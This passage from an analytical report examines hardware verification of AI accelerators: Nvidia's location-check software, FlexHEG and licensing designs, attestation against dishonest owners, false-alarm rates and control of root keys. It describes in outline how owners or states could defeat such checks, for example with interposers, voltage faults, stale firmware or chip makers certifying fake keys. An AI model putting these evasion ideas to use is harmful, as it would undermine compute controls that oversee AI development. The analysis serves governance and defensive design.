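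The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, says working prototypes already run on H100s. A prototype shows that a chip can respond to a challenge, but not how many properly working chips would fail the check in a worldwide system or how hard it would be for a smuggler to cheat. CSET proposes that regulators first let companies test different methods and then decide which to require.

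Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards location checks. In December 2025, it presented its fleet software as an optional service for monitoring the temperature, power use and performance of GPUs. It made the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control programmes. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the company will now require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

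The software uses data about the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of Epoch's estimate for frontier AI chips worldwide, though the new requirement should increase the number.

Nvidia says operators install a small program, or agent, on each server with ordinary Linux tools. The agent sends data to Nvidia's service, and the product includes functions for integrity checks and attestation. The cloud company controls the server, so the "Lying Endpoint" problem applies here too. A report signed by the GPU can reduce the problem for firmware. To verify location, the GPU itself would have to sign the timed reply, because otherwise an operator could run the agent somewhere else.

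Older chips may have less protection. According to daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's announcement, the cryptographic integrity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service also monitors the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but apparently without that check.

Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A failed check could stop the chip from working, so false alarms would matter much more.

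### What future hardware might add

Ansari, who works at the University of Chester, sorted 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how ready they are:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software-based location checks, attestation that builds on existing commercial features |
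| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, attestation that resists a state with physical access, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve, limits on networking built into chips |

Attestation has two ratings because the features that protect a cloud customer were not designed to resist the chip's owner. The ratings are Ansari's judgements based on published work; he did not test the mechanisms. Where sources disagreed about readiness, he chose the more cautious assessment.

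Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting of operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with this feature would take four more years to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, a regulator could not rely on such chips before about 2032, and perhaps not before 2034.

The most ambitious design in the survey is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), by Petrie and colleagues. Whereas a TPM is passive, FlexHEG would place a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, and put both in a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor would read the instructions and data that pass in and out, so it could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and sign statements about what the chip had done.

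The enclosure would address interposers by leaving no exposed connection between the AI chip and the component that monitors it. If someone broke into the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can enforce. Strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much it slows an AI chip to pass all its traffic through another processor, and that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

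The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, and a chip maker could adapt these more cheaply. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Another design by Petrie would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each could shut down part of the chip if there were no valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added defences against voltage faults and against attackers who measure the chip's power use.

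### When the owner wants false evidence

A government office attests its own laptops to find out whether any of them are compromised. In AI verification, the owner has possession of the hardware and may be trying to deceive the verifier.

Recording keys and updating firmware are routine in an office, but they have to work differently when the verifier cannot trust the hardware's owner. An office can record a laptop's key at enrolment, while the machine is in trusted hands. For AI accelerators, someone other than the owner has to record each chip's key, preferably before the chip leaves its maker. An office also has good reason to install firmware fixes, but an owner who wants to cheat has a reason to keep the flawed version, so the verifier needs a deadline after which it rejects old firmware.

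The owner also has far more time than a laptop thief and can practise on spare chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken the attestation features of server processors, and makers of confidential computing products generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their security guarantees.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule would mostly attack the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware should stop many of these attacks. Well-funded groups could measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage to get past a licence check. States could edit a chip's circuits in a laboratory, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried about a state that inserts a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production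 run would have it.

The argument about scale holds for circuit editing but not for every physical attack. The attack on AMD's integrated TPM took three hours for a new machine. At that rate, attacking a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year, which a state could easily afford. If each chip took ten minutes, one person could finish within a year. Exploiting a flaw in code that all the chips share would require no physical work.

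In other respects, AI clusters should be easier to verify than offices. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. This production is more concentrated than that of PCs, so a registry could start at a few factories.

Reference values should also be less of a problem. The imaginary government department had 12,800 valid boot states. A data centre with three GPU models, five firmware versions for each and four driver versions would have only

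3 × 5 × 4 = 60

valid combinations, and the GPU's maker could supply the expected values. This covers only the GPUs. The servers around them have their own firmware and operating systems, often from other companies, so some of the trouble with missing reference values would remain.

The cloud companies that attest their own fleets also know already what each server should run. An AI verifier would lack this advantage, because it would have to learn the intended configuration from an owner or chip maker that it might not trust.

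Inspectors could make up for some of this. Unlike an office laptop, an AI cluster stays in one building, where inspectors can seal the racks, install cameras and return without notice. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe also includes measuring power and network traffic from outside the chips and rerunning some of the declared workloads. The inspectors can have the power cut off if doubts remain.

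Seals and visits help against the physical attacks that TPMs handle worst. An inspector might find an interposer, and an owner who opens a server to reset a component has to break a seal. Ansari argues for a standard of tamper evidence like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material, because no chip can withstand every attack. Attestation would cover the time between visits, and inspectors would look for physical tampering that could make attestation unreliable.

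### Daily checks on 100,000 accelerators

There appears to be no published false-alarm rate for accelerator attestation, so the rates in this example are assumptions. A verifier checks 100,000 accelerators once a day. A healthy accelerator sometimes fails the check, perhaps because of a network fault or because the verifier's list of approved software lacks a new driver.

| Share of healthy accelerators that fail a check | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Chance that all 10,000 accelerators in a healthy cluster pass |
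|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 365,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 36,500 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3,650 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 365 | 90% |

The last column assumes that failures are independent. That column matters if a treaty allows a training run only when every accelerator in the cluster passes. Even a verifier that passes 99.99% of healthy chips would block such a cluster on most days.

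At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, investigating the alarms would occupy 25 people every day if each alarm took two hours. Responding to the alarms could be a bigger burden than investigating them. Under the MITRE framework, if one GPU fails, the whole server fails and immediately loses its trusted status. With eight GPUs in each server, 100 false alarms would affect nearly 800 accelerators.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Spina and colleagues recommend checking a running workload every 60 seconds by default. At the same false-alarm rate, checking every accelerator that often would produce 144,000 false alarms a day.

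Waiting for a second failure helps if the violation lasts. Suppose smugglers have moved 50 of the accelerators, and these fail every day. On the first day, the verifier gets 50 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If it investigates only chips that fail on two consecutive days, it still catches all 50 but gets only about one false alarm every ten days.

This works less well for workloads, because an owner could run something prohibited and restore the approved software before the next check. It also fails when many errors have the same cause. If 5% of the fleet installs a driver that is missing from the reference list, the verifier gets 5,000 alarms that continue until somebody updates the list. July's Windows update and Google's software rollouts caused failures of this kind.

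### Who would hold the root keys?

Whoever controls the chip maker's root key can certify keys for chips that do not exist.

Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training, and one of them uses accelerators from a domestic company. That state's government could order the company to certify 10,000 keys that exist only in software. Ordinary computers could then use these keys to sign false reports while the real accelerators ran a prohibited training job. The other state's verifier would see valid signatures, fresh nonces and approved firmware.

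Spina and colleagues ask verifiers to decide which organisations to trust. A verifier can check a certificate chain that leads directly to the chip maker's root key. It can also rely on a cloud company, or on an online service that the chip maker runs, such as Nvidia's attestation service. Under the framework's strictest policy, the verifier accepts only the certificate chain, but it still has to trust the chip maker. When one state is checking a rival's compliance, the rival's government may control the chip maker.

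CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers for location checks, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. This makes sense for a country enforcing its own rules, but a rival state would have little reason to see an operator certified by a US agency as neutral.

Rival states could reduce their dependence on one root key in several ways, none of them complete:

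- Inspectors from both sides could record every chip's public key at the factory and accept no others later. The maker could then no longer invent chips, but it might have kept copies of the private keys, as is possible when factory equipment generates them.
- Each state could install its own security component in the other's servers. The host state would worry that the component was also spying on it.
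- Both could use an open design for the root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which Petrie and colleagues recommend for FlexHEG. Engineers on each side could study the design, but they would also have to take apart a sample of finished chips to see whether the factory had followed it.

Whoever holds the keys that authorise a chip to run can shut down another country's computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari rates such joint control as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

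The IAEA can inspect a reactor but cannot shut it down remotely. An AI agreement could have the same limit, using keys to sign evidence but not to control the hardware. The governments would then have to negotiate over each failed check, and the suspected training run could continue while they did.
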